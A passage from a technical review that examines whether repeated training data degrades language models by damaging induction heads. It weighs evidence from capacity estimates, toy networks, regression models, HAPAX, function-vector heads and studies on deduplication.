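of a model with $N$ parameters. In the best-known case from 2022, the pool held 100 million tokens and the loss was about 2 nats, which makes 289 million bits. A model with 800 million parameters could store about 2.9 billion, so the pool would fill 10% of it. In the experiments of Chudnovsky and colleagues, the most damaging pool for the model with 344 million parameters held about 4.5 million tokens. At a loss of 3 nats, that is 19.5 million bits, or 1.6% of the model's capacity.

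Hernandez and colleagues suspect that damage peaks where memorizing takes "a large fraction of the model's capacity". A fraction of 1.6% is not large, though 10% might barely qualify. The harmful band is also very wide by this measure. For the model with 800 million parameters, it runs from 43 repeats, where the repeated text fills 23% of the model, to about 1,800, where it fills 0.6%.

Using up that much capacity should also raise the loss only slightly. If memorized text took up a tenth of the larger model and left the rest intact, the model would perform like one with 720 million parameters. By the scaling law, its loss would rise from 2.00 to about 2.03, but Hernandez and colleagues measured a rise to nearly 2.2.

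Morris and colleagues observed double descent in their models. Test performance was worst when the amount of information in the training set was close to the model's capacity, and it improved quickly once there was too much to memorize. They suggest that a model that can no longer store examples individually has to learn what they have in common. If the same rule held for a repeated pool, the damage should peak when the pool nearly fills the model's capacity, which makes a peak at a tenth or a sixtieth of capacity harder to explain. The comparison is loose, however, because Morris and colleagues trained repeatedly on one dataset, with no new text alongside it.

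One reply is that a model can store far less than 3.6 bits per parameter in an ordinary training run. In this experiment, Morris and colleagues trained models with at most 20 million parameters for a million updates of 2,048 sequences each. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by Allen-Zhu and Li in which transformers stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. The worst repeat counts in the two cases above were about 100 and 155. Capacity also varies between setups. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for small transformers trained on random labels.

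The capacity estimate also depends on which parameters it includes. Half of the 344-million-parameter model's parameters are in the matrices that convert between tokens and vectors, and these may be of little use for storing passages. The table shows the share of capacity that the pool would fill under each assumption.

| Bits per parameter | 800M model, 100M-token pool | 344M model, 4.5M-token pool | 344M model, translation tables excluded |
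|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.6 | 10% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| 1.0 | 36% | 6% | 12% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 7% | 14% |

If we assume the lowest capacity, the claim becomes fairly plausible for the larger model, because losing 45% of its parameters would raise its loss to about 2.17, most of the way to the measured value. The claim still doesn't fully explain the smaller model's result. Even if 14% of that model were unavailable and the tenth of training spent on copies taught it nothing, the two together would waste about 23% of the computation, compared with the measured 33%.

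A model that has stored one bit per parameter after 100 showings still has room, since more showings would let it store more. Basareh and colleagues make this point with very small transformers that learned up to about 50,000 random facts. They showed each fact as many as 40,000 times and searched extensively for good training settings. The number of facts a model could learn perfectly then grew exponentially with the length of its vectors, much faster than the linear growth with parameters found in earlier studies. If training time is the limit in ordinary training, copies may do harm by changing the weights rather than by taking up room.

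The smallest models may really have run out of room. The model whose copying broke down had 1.5 million parameters and was trained with a repeated fraction of 50%. According to the fitted band, the pools of repeated text that harm it contain between 1.2 and 34 million tokens. The scaling law gives a model this size a loss of about 4.8 nats per token, and at that loss even the smallest pool contains over 8 million bits. At 3.6 bits each, 1.5 million parameters can hold only 5.4 million. Translation tables would probably add 13 million parameters. If these could also store text, the smallest pool would fill about a sixth of the model, but the largest would still be several times too big. The most dramatic failure of copying therefore occurred where a shortage of capacity is most plausible, so it is a doubtful guide to models hundreds of times larger.

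### Toy networks that store examples or features

Repeated text could displace something useful even if it needs little room. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Anthropic, demonstrated this kind of competition in very small networks. It built on the idea of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This works well when features are sparse, because two features that are rarely active together rarely interfere.

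Each input was a list of 10,000 numbers, of which about ten were not zero. The network compressed it to a vector $h$, usually of only two numbers, and then tried to reconstruct the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network's middle layer was too small to retain most of the input, and the amount of training data determined what it kept.

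With a few training examples, each example got its own direction, and the compressed examples formed the corners of a regular polygon. The 10,000 features had no obvious pattern. The network could reconstruct the examples it had seen but had learned nothing useful for new ones. With many thousands of examples, five of the features formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the others. It could then reconstruct those five features even in new inputs. At dataset sizes in between, the arrangement was messy and the test loss had a clear bump. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the experiment, found the same three stages, although his bump was far higher and covered a wider range of dataset sizes.

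Jermyn also tried repeating an example. Two or three copies made no visible difference. But when one example appeared five times in a dataset of 30,000, or less than 0.02% of the data, the network learned a separate direction for it and only four of the five general features it would otherwise have learned.

This result is the most direct demonstration that a repeated example can displace general knowledge. However, the proportion displaced means little for language models, because a network with room for only five features cannot store an example without losing a large share of what it has learned. A large model could lose a much smaller share. The toy network also has no attention heads, so it cannot show why copying would suffer.

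Henighan and colleagues give a reason to expect memorization to use little of a language model's capacity. Since a model never reads two memorized passages at the same position, it could pack many of them into the same neurons with almost no interference. This would be far less wasteful than devoting one neuron to each passage. A model that packed passages this way would need to give up little else to memorize the repeated text.

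### A peak without any circuits

Repetition can harm a model without displacing anything in it. Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the peak in a linear regression, which has a fixed number of coefficients and no circuits, and they propose it as a simple statistical account of the effect.

In their model, an outcome $y$ depends exactly on $p$ independent random quantities, but the learner observes only $m$ of them. Statisticians call such a regression misspecified. The unobserved part of the outcome, $z$, has real causes but acts as noise for the learner. In a small sample, $z$ will happen to correlate with some of the observed quantities, and the learner will fit this chance correlation as if it were a real pattern. Rocks and Mehta (2020), in *Memorizing without overfitting*, showed more generally that when a model is too simple for its data, the signal it can't capture can act as noise,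 causing it to overfit even data that contain no random error.

The training set contains $n$ examples that appear once and $d$ examples that appear $r$ times each. Least squares fits the coefficients, and their error depends on the sum, over all rows, of each row's observed quantities multiplied by its $z$. If $r$ rows are independent, their values of $z$ differ in sign and partly cancel, so the variance of their sum grows in proportion to $r$. But $r$ copies of a row all have the same $z$, so their sum is $r$ times one contribution and has $r^2$ times its variance.

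The copies also make the learner appear to have more evidence, but only in proportion to $r$. Let $C_u$ be the matrix that summarizes the observed quantities in the unique examples, and $C_d$ the same for one copy of each repeated example. The evidence is then $G = C_u + rC_d$, while the variance of the misleading sum is proportional to $V = C_u + r^2C_d$. The expected test loss is

$$\lVert\beta_{\text{out}}\rVert^2\left[1+\operatorname{tr}\!\left(G^{-1}\,V\,G^{-1}\right)\right].$$

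Here $\beta_{\text{out}}$ contains the true coefficients of the unobserved quantities. The 1 in the brackets is the error that no learner restricted to the observed quantities can avoid. The trace, the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, measures the extra error from patterns that do not hold in new data.

Two limiting cases explain the shape of the curve. If the repeated pool has many more examples than there are observed quantities, $C_u$ and $C_d$ are close to $n$ and $d$ times the identity matrix. With $T = n+rd$ rows in total and a repeated fraction of $f = rd/T$, the extra error reduces to about

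$$\frac{m\,(1-f+f r)}{T}.$$

When $f$ is 10%, showing each example in the pool ten times makes this error 1.9 times as large as it would be if every example were new. The increase is proportional to $f(r-1)$. Chai and Xiong found nearly the same relationship in language models at moderate repeat counts, where the extra loss was roughly proportional to the repeated fraction times the repeat count.

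The other case is a tiny pool shown very many times. If the pool has far fewer examples than there are observed quantities, the learner can fit every repeated example exactly and still have many directions left for everything else. Within the directions that the repeated examples occupy, the factor $r^2$ is divided by $r$ twice, so further copies change nothing, and the damage is limited to those few directions. The results are worst in between, when the pool has enough weight to distort the fit but is too large for the learner to fit within a few directions.

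Chudnovsky and colleagues derived the formula exactly but demonstrated the peak through simulations rather than proof. Direct regressions on simulated data agreed with the formula. The most damaging pool grew as the learner observed more quantities, as it did with model size in their transformers. The number of unique examples had little effect on the peak's location, which resembles their finding that longer training barely moved it. When copies made up a tenth of the sample, the number of useful examples fell sharply at intermediate repeat counts and partly recovered at extreme ones.

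Test loss can peak at an intermediate repeat count even in linear regression, which has no attention heads. Many mechanisms can produce such a peak, so the peak alone does not establish whether repetition has damaged a language model's induction heads. Linear regression has no features to learn, no order in which to learn them and no context to copy from. It performs only one task, so it cannot be used to test whether repetition harms copying more than other abilities.

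The two accounts could also both be right about transformers. A repeated document contains many chance patterns, such as an unusual word after a common one, and a hundred copies make each pattern count a hundred times as much as it should. Learning these patterns could change the weights of an induction head as well as any others, but the regression gives no reason to expect induction heads to be especially affected.

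### Why copying might be the part that suffers

Competition for limited space does not obviously single out copying either. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, analysed a network that learns many regression tasks at once with too few neurons for all their features. The best network keeps the features with the highest utility, defined as

$$\text{utility} = \text{frequency of the task} \times \text{strength of the feature}.$$

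A new feature permanently displaces an existing one only if it has higher utility than the weakest feature the network has kept. Repetition makes a text more frequent, so memorizing it could displace something, but the least useful features should go first. Induction heads help wherever a text repeats itself, and they form very early in training, which suggests that their utility is high. By this reasoning, memorized text should displace rare facts and unusual phrases long before it weakens copying.

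The analysis treats each feature as independent, but an induction circuit needs heads in two layers to work together, and damage to the heads in either layer disables it. Copying could therefore be more fragile than one would expect from its usefulness.

Huang and colleagues also found that small networks partly learned a rare task each time it appeared, then lost it as training on common tasks resumed. Larger networks retained more between appearances. In a family of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, the researchers also found less interference between tasks in the larger models. These findings may help explain why the most damaging number of repeats is lower for larger models, since they need fewer exposures to memorize the repeated text. They do not explain why the amount of computation wasted at that point grows with model size.

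Better evidence for a conflict between memorizing and copying comes from image-labelling experiments like those of Chan and colleagues, in which a model could either remember each character's label or find it earlier in the sequence. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to a hundred times as many training steps. Every sequence contained the answer, so looking it up was always enough. The models learned to look up labels, but later lost the ability and relied increasingly on remembered ones, while their training loss kept falling. Making the models deeper did not prevent this.

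How often the characters recurred made a large difference. With more distinct characters, each appeared less often and in-context learning faded more slowly. A moderately uneven distribution, with a few common characters and many rare ones, delayed the loss further. But when a few characters dominated the training data, the models never learned to use the context. Penalizing large weights slowed the decline and may have stopped it. These results resemble what we would expect of repeated text from the incentive argument, although the models never had to sacrifice performance on other data to memorize the labels.

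A trade-off between fit and simplicity might explain the timing. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on limited sets of tasks. In one experiment, the model saw balls drawn from one of $D$ urns and had to predict the next. A model that has memorized the urns can identify which one the balls came from, while a general strategy estimates the proportions from the balls drawn so far and works for any urn. Memorizing fits the training data better but becomes more complex as $D$ grows. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly by weighing fit against complexity and giving fit more weight as training continued. For intermediate values of $D$, the general strategy therefore came first and memorization replaced it later, after a delay that grew faster than in proportion to $D$. Language models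 might similarly memorize a small pool of repeated documents early and a very large pool never, but nobody has fitted this account to models trained on such data.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, traced the change to particular heads in a two-layer, attention-only transformer. Each sequence contained two labelled characters followed by a third to label. At first, the model had an ordinary induction circuit. It later settled on a hybrid strategy, in which it memorized each character's label but gave that label only if it appeared somewhere in the context. When the researchers swapped the two labels, the model followed the swapped labels early in training but chose the memorized label at the end.

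The hybrid strategy consists of skip-trigrams, in which a label earlier in the sequence, followed by a familiar character, makes the model predict that label. The second-layer heads, which had been the induction heads, stayed almost the same, while the first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. To confirm this, the researchers took snapshots from throughout training and replaced the second layer in each with its final version. The models still made the same shift from induction to memorized labels. When the researchers instead froze the first layer at some point in training, the shift stopped there.

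This closely resembles Hernandez and colleagues' suggestion that a skip-trigram head had replaced an induction head in one of their damaged models. It also shows that a model can lose its induction circuit without losing the head that does the copying. If repeated text had the same effect in language models, prefix matching would fall because the earlier previous-token heads had changed, but the later heads could still copy whatever they attended to. Comparing the previous-token heads of a damaged and a healthy model would be a simple test.

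The two strategies also helped each other. When the researchers shuffled the labels between sequences, so that only looking them up could work, the model struggled to learn. It learned quickly once they gave it a second layer from a model that had settled on the hybrid strategy. But a model that fully learned the hybrid strategy first never acquired in-context learning, even on data that would normally have produced it. The strategies therefore do more than compete for space, and whether memorizing helps or blocks copying can depend on which forms first.

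The effect is probably milder in language models. In the labelling experiments, the same characters kept returning and a memorized label was always correct. In the main experiment by Hernandez and colleagues, however, 90% of the tokens came from text that appeared only once. A model cannot predict such text from memory, so copying remains useful there. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues also found that in-context learning persisted when the matching character in the context was exactly the same image rather than another drawing of it. Copying in ordinary text usually meets this condition because it involves exactly the same tokens.

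### Confining memorization to chosen neurons

If memorized text harms a model by occupying components it needs for other things, storing that text in separate components should help. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tested whether this separation is possible. They wanted to remove memorized text for privacy and copyright reasons, rather than to prevent the damage from repetition.

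Researchers first trained a model on 20,000 short children's stories shown once and 100 stories shown 128 times each, so repeats made up about 39% of the stories in its training data. They then tried to find and switch off the neurons that stored the repeated stories, but this also made the model worse at predicting new stories. In a second version, they attached a string of random tokens to each repeated story, and switching off the neurons that stored those strings did less harm. The model seems to have stored natural text with much the same components it used to predict text in general.

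Forcing a separation during training did not work either. The researchers divided the neurons in the MLP layers into two groups, so that repeated stories updated only one group and all other stories updated only the other. The model learned more slowly and ended up much worse on new stories. Removing the neurons reserved for memorization made the model even worse, because the rest of it had come to depend on them. Some components evidently have to learn from both kinds of text.

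Memorization sinks are a looser arrangement. About 70% of the MLP neurons are active for every story. The remaining 30% form a pool, and each story activates its own selection from it, the same one every time the story appears. The shared neurons learn from all the stories, but what they store about any one story tends to fade as they train on others. The neurons selected for that story are disturbed less often and keep the details. After training, the researchers switched off the whole pool.

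The model then predicted new stories about as well as one trained normally. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from almost zero to about two thirds of the loss of a model that had not memorized them. The method also worked on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 1 and 2 billion tokens of mostly web text with some repeated stories. Removing the sinks closed at least half the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. The method still worked when up to about 10% of the labels identifying repeats were wrong, but it isolated the repeated text less well when half were wrong.

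These experiments support the idea that memorizing and general prediction share components in an ordinary model. They do not show that separating these components repairs the damage from repetition, because the model predicted new stories better when trained with the repeated stories than when the repeats were left out. Hernandez and colleagues used a much harder standard, comparing repeats with an equal amount of new text. Ghosal and colleagues also did not measure copying or prefix matching. A stronger test would add sinks to a model trained at the most damaging repeat count and compare its copying with that of an ordinary model trained on the same data.

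The sinks consist of MLP neurons because earlier research found that MLP layers play a large part in storing memorized text. If these layers do most of the storing, it is less clear why attention heads, which have separate weights, should lose their function. Some conflict could still arise because both kinds of component share the vectors that pass between layers. But Hernandez and colleagues found the clearest failures to copy names in attention-only models, which have no MLP layers. Those models had to store memorized text in the attention heads or the translation tables, so a direct conflict with copying was much harder to avoid than in a normal transformer.

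## Whether damaged induction heads explain the lost performance

Memorizing repeated text could weaken a model's induction heads and raise its test loss separately, without the weaker heads causing the higher loss. Hernandez and colleagues word their conclusion with this in mind. They write that the damage to the heads "co-occurs" with worse test loss, and offer it as a possible mechanism. It is easy to read more into their results, because they bear on three different claims:

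- Repetition damages induction heads. Testing this properly means comparing what the heads contribute in damaged and healthy models, for example by removing them, as well as where they attend.
- The damaged heads cause the rise in test loss. This calls for an intervention that protects or repairs the heads while the repeated text stays in the training data.
- The damaged heads impair in-context learning in general. To show this, researchers would have to give damaged models tasks that depend on the prompt but can't be solved by copying from it.

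Hernandez and colleagues also see their results as further evidence that induction heads are the source of in-context learning, since copying and prefix matching got worse together. But a common cause of both declines would produce the same pattern. They measured only loss and attention, so the best evidence on what weak induction heads do to a model comes from models trained without deliberate repetition.

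### How much test loss depends on copying

Şahin and colleagues built HAPAX, the model trained without reward for copying, to find out which abilities depend on copying. They trained it and a normal model, each with a billion parameters, on the same 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile, but HAPAX's loss excluded the 31.7% of tokens that completed a pair already seen in the context. By the end of training, HAPAX's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than the normal model's.

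HAPAX was also much worse at predicting ordinary text. After 5,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens, its validation loss was 3.76 nats per token, compared with 2.67 for the normal model. The control model, which ignored the same number of tokens but chose them at random, had a loss of 2.70. Learning from fewer tokens therefore raised the loss by only 0.03 nats, compared with 1.09 for removing the reward for copying.

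The whole difference in loss seems to come from tokens that a model could have copied. On the other tokens, HAPAX had a lower loss than the normal model at both positions the researchers checked, the 50th and the 500th. If 31.7% of the tokens account for the full 1.09 nats, HAPAX's loss on those tokens was about 3.4 nats higher on average, so it typically gave the right token a probability about 30 times lower than the normal model did.

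A model that merely lacked induction heads would probably lose much less performance than HAPAX did, because HAPAX's training effectively penalized copying. Suppose that "Mr" was followed by "Smith" earlier in a text. When "Mr" appears again, the next word counts toward training only if it isn't "Smith", so copying is wrong in every case that counts. HAPAX therefore learned to avoid repeats, and its accuracy on repeated passages of natural text fell as training went on.

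We can get a lower estimate from the models of Olsson and colleagues. As induction heads formed, the loss at the 500th token fell at least 0.25 nats further below the loss at the 50th. This probably understates the value of copying, which also helps predict the 50th token.

None of the papers compares these figures with the damage from repetition, but a rough comparison is possible. In the best-known case from 2022, test loss rose by about 0.2 nats. That is between a fifth and four fifths of the reduction in loss that copying seems to provide, so weaker copying could explain the entire rise. It probably can't explain the most extreme case, in which 90% of the training tokens were repeated and effective size fell by a factor of up to 73. By the same scaling law, that is a rise of about 1.6 nats for a model with 800 million parameters, which is more than even HAPAX lost. The comparison ignores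 differences in training text and context length, but it suggests that such heavy repetition damages something besides copying.

Researchers could test this more directly, without a new training method, by splitting a damaged model's test loss between tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the text and tokens that don't. If only copying had failed, the loss on the second group would match that of an undamaged model. If the loss had risen equally on both groups, induction heads would be a poor explanation. No study appears to have reported this split for a model trained on a heavily repeated pool of data.

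### Tasks whose answers are not in the prompt

Copying matters for test loss because it helps predict nearly a third of ordinary text, but it doesn't help with many of the tasks a prompt can contain. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model has to work out the task from the examples and then produce "Cairo", which isn't in the prompt. Şahin and colleagues call such tasks abstractive. On 34 of them, with five examples each, HAPAX scored 19.5% on average and the normal model scored 20.6%.

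Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often turns up among the examples by chance and a model can score well by repeating a common label. The researchers therefore ran the tests again with examples that never contained the right answer. The table shows average accuracy for both sets of tests.

| Type of task | Normal | HAPAX | Normal, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
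|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Letters and spelling (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Grammar and word meaning (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Questions about whole passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All (34) | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

HAPAX's lead when the answer is excluded, 22.1% to 15.1%, does not show that it understands the tasks better, because excluding the answer makes every label in the examples wrong. This penalizes a model that tends to copy and favours one trained to avoid repeats. On a sentiment task, the normal model's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 2.7%. The grammar and translation tasks are more informative because excluding the answer made almost no difference there. HAPAX did better on both. For example, it put verbs into the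 past tense correctly 78.2% of the time, compared with 55.3% for the normal model.

HAPAX did much worse than the normal model when the answer was in the prompt. It correctly picked the first of three listed words 19.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the normal model. It found the name of a person in a sentence 19.9% of the time, compared with 72.0%. Weak copying therefore harms a substantial part of in-context learning, but leaves the ability to infer a task and produce an answer that isn't in the prompt largely intact.

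The pattern held in models with 2.8 billion parameters, where HAPAX scored 25.2% and the normal model scored 23.0%. With the answer excluded, the scores were 30.3% and 18.4%. Two more training runs at the original size also looked similar. But accuracy was low on many tasks, barely exceeding 2% on translation from Polish, so the tests provide little evidence about harder kinds of reasoning.

A stricter version of HAPAX also ignored tokens that completed a pair merely similar to an earlier one. This removed 52.5% of the tokens and cut random copying by 89%. Average accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9%, or 12.8% with the answer excluded. These abilities may need some copying after all, or the model may have missed too much other useful training. The control with randomly ignored tokens matched only the milder version, so it can't show which explanation is right.

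HAPAX also had weak copying from the start, which may differ from losing it later. When Şahin and colleagues disabled two previous-token heads in the normal model, its in-context accuracy fell close to zero, while HAPAX's accuracy fell gradually as they disabled more heads. Apparently, a model can learn these tasks without a strong copying circuit, but a model that develops one during training can come to depend on parts of it. Whether repetition does the same harm as HAPAX's training therefore depends on when repetition damages the heads, which nobody has measured.

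### Function-vector heads

Another kind of attention head seems to do much of the work on abstractive tasks. A function-vector head carries a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate, such as "name the capital". To find such heads, researchers first average a head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffle the answers in new prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrate anything, and put the averaged output in place of the head's own. The head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer:

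$$S_{\text{FV}} = p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt, head output replaced}) - p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt}).$$

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Each group was the 2% of heads with the highest scores for that type. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. But the scores were correlated, with function-vector heads typically at about the 90th to 95th percentile for prefix matching.

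The researchers then disabled heads by replacing their outputs with an average, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Disabling function-vector heads did the most harm, especially in larger models. Disabling induction heads also did more harm than disabling random ones, but most of that effect disappeared when the researchers spared the top function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads then did about as little harm as disabling random heads. In the smallest model, induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally. The models in the repetition experiments had at most about a billion parameters, so damage to their induction heads might have affected such tasks more than it would in a larger model.

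Yin and Steinhardt found the opposite pattern when they measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. In models above 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads changed this measure more than disabling function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models got larger. The measure mostly reflects copying, since HAPAX did worse than the normal model only when the measure included tokens that a model could copy. Chen and colleagues used nearly the same measure, which limits what can be concluded from the link they found between induction heads and in-context learning.

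Olsson and colleagues also found that removing most heads other than induction heads made in-context learning appear to improve. Some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge or the context, so a model that gets worse at using general knowledge benefits more from the context. Damage from repeated data could have the same effect, and the decline in in-context learning that Hernandez and colleagues observed would then understate the real one.

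Induction heads might still help function-vector heads form during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, and no heads changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning induction helps a model develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. If so, repeated data that harmed induction heads early could have wider effects later. HAPAX is evidence against the view that strong induction heads are necessary, since it developed function-vector heads that mattered for abstractive tasks even though its induction heads were weak. But some prefix matching survived in HAPAX, and that may have been enough to help function-vector heads form.

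### Evidence that induction heads matter more widely

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They disabled the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in two much larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. For comparison, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

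In one task, the models had to label sequences of four letters "Foo" if they alternated, like "X H X H", and "Bar" otherwise. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B was right 91.3% of the time. Disabling the 1% of its heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered this to 59.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, while disabling random heads lowered it only to 85.9%. InternLM2-20B's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 73.4% when the high-scoring heads were disabled, and to 86.9% when random heads were.

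The effect also appeared on real text. Crosbie and Shutova measured how much accuracy improved when a prompt included ten examples instead of none. When Llama-3-8B had to judge whether sentences were subjective, disabling the top 1% of heads removed 63.8% of this improvement, while disabling random heads removed 11.8%. On a sentiment task, disabling the top heads removed 113% of it, so the model did worse with examples than without them.

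They also left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. On the alternating letters, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell to 65.3%, nearly as low as when they disabled the heads entirely. This suggests that the heads matter because of the induction pattern rather than some unrelated function.

These results conflict with HAPAX less than they seem to. In all of these tasks, the answer is one of a few labels repeated in the examples, so a model can do well by finding the right earlier label and copying it. HAPAX also did much worse than the normal model on such tasks, scoring 5.6% against 32.7% on sorting news articles by subject, for example. The two studies differ mainly on how much of in-context learning such tasks represent.

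Crosbie and Shutova's results are harder to reconcile with Yin and Steinhardt's. Crosbie and Shutova did not spare function-vector heads, so Yin and Steinhardt would attribute part of the effect to heads that score highly on both the induction and function-vector measures. Crosbie and Shutova's blocking experiment only partly addresses this objection, because it hid the example labels from the final position, and a function-vector head might need to read those labels too. They also regard prefix matching as a proxy for induction and say that other mechanisms may contribute.

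How much a model relies on its induction heads also depends on its training data. Sabry and Belz disabled the strongest induction heads in models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Models trained only on natural text lost 22.6%, 14.6% and 19.5% of their score on a set of in-context tasks, while models of the same sizes whose training text included repeated random snippets lost 4.9%, 10.3% and 14.5%. Disabling random heads in the smallest natural-text model raised its score by 17%, so these numbers are noisy.

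In the smallest model, the snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers but also raised test loss on natural text by about 0.17 nats. At a billion parameters, the increase was about 0.06 nats. Some of this comes from replacing natural text with random tokens. Still, a model can have both more induction activity and a higher test loss, so we can't predict the change in loss from a change in prefix matching. Repetition might remove heads that have many substitutes, which would raise the loss only a little, or it might remove the few heads that a model trained on natural text depends on.

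### Protecting or restoring the heads

No published study appears to have protected or restored induction heads in a model trained on a heavily repeated pool and measured how much of the lost performance came back. That experiment would test the causal claim directly. It would need four models, trained on unique or repeated data and with or without the protection, because protecting the heads might also help a healthy model. Let $L_u$ and $L_r$ be the test losses after training on unique and repeated data, and $L_u^{+}$ and $L_r^{+}$ the losses with protected heads. The share of the damage that protection prevents is then

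$$\frac{(L_r-L_r^{+})-(L_u-L_u^{+})}{L_r-L_u}.$$

Suppose repetition raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.20, and protection brings it back to 2.08 but also lowers the healthy model's loss from 2.00 to 1.98. If we subtract the healthy model's improvement, protection would have prevented half of the damage, $(0.12-0.02)/0.20$.

Several methods could provide the protection. Researchers could freeze the circuit once it has formed, including its previous-token heads, or transplant one from a healthy model. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe a way to do it through the training data. They estimate how each part of a model would respond if particular tokens counted slightly more in training. If $\chi$ is the matrix of these responses, a small change $dh$ in the weighting of the data changes the internal measurements by $d\mu=\chi\,dh$. To get a desired change, they solve the equation in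 reverse,

$$dh=\chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}},$$

where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that may not have one. In a language model with 3 million parameters, giving more weight to tokens connected with the induction circuit made it form sooner. Giving them less weight delayed the circuit or prevented it. Applied to a model with a repeated pool, the method might keep the circuit strong, but the new weighting would also change what the rest of the model learns.

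Interfering with the heads directly also has problems. Şahin and colleagues reset every head in a 160-million-parameter model whose prefix-matching score exceeded 0.3. The model then grew about three times as many induction heads as a normal one. When they also reset the optimizer's stored information about those heads, training got stuck. The regrowth makes the result from 2022 more puzzling, because most of the text in the best-known case was unique and still rewarded copying. If repetition suppresses induction heads there, it must also keep them from recovering.

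A simpler test would use models with a built-in copying component, like those in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, which don't have to rely on induction heads to copy. Researchers could train these models on a repeated pool of data and first check that they still copied well. If their test loss rose as much as that of standard models, the weakened induction heads would look like a side effect of memorization rather than the cause of the lost performance.

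## Whether the internal evidence influenced deduplication

Many developers were already removing duplicates when Hernandez and colleagues published their study in May 2022, so evidence about induction heads cannot have prompted the practice. It could still have given developers another reason to deduplicate, or changed which duplicates they remove. Some later papers cite the study as a reason to deduplicate, but they cite its results on test loss and memorization rather than those on induction heads. None of the pipelines described below selects duplicates for removal by their likely effect on copying.

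### The reasons developers had before May 2022

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (July 2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found duplicates in all four of the standard English datasets they examined. In C4, a large collection of cleaned web pages, one 61-word sentence about wedding design appeared 61,036 times. Near copies of other documents made up 3.0% of the documents in C4 and 13.6% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles. Passages of at least 50 tokens that also occurred elsewhere made up 7.2% of the tokens in C4 and 19.4% of those in RealNews.

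Lee and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 and on two deduplicated versions of it. After one epoch, 1.9% of the tokens that the ordinary model generated without a prompt belonged to long passages copied from its training data, compared with 0.19% and 0.14% for the models trained on deduplicated data. Deduplication did not raise perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, and in some cases lowered it by up to 10%, equivalent to reducing the loss by about 0.1 nats.

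Another reason for deduplication was to make tests fairer. In RealNews, 14.4% of the validation articles had a near copy in the training set. Transformer-XL, an earlier model, had a perplexity of 10.1 on validation passages with such copies and 23.6 on the others, so its overall score partly reflected memorization.

Hernandez and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues for the claim that duplicates greatly impair performance on downstream tasks. This overstates the findings, since Lee and colleagues explicitly left downstream tasks aside and found only modest improvements in perplexity.

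*Scaling Language Models* (December 2021), DeepMind's paper on its Gopher models, provided better evidence on performance. The researchers trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 5-gigabyte samples of their web text, taken at successive stages of cleaning. Simple quality filters dramatically lowered the loss on three outside datasets, and removing duplicates lowered it substantially further. The researchers think the test understated the benefit because small samples contain fewer copies. A random 1% sample, for example, has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of including both copies of a duplicated page. Hernandez and colleagues single out these experiments as notable public evidence on how data-cleaning choices affect a model.

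Privacy was a separate motive for deduplication, and a good one even if the copies do no harm to test loss. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, generated text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often training passages reappeared. On average, the models produced a passage that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. An attacker also has to work out which generated passages are real training data, and the standard methods did little better than guessing for passages that occurred only once. A model trained on deduplicated C4 reproduced about 20 times less training text than one trained on the original.

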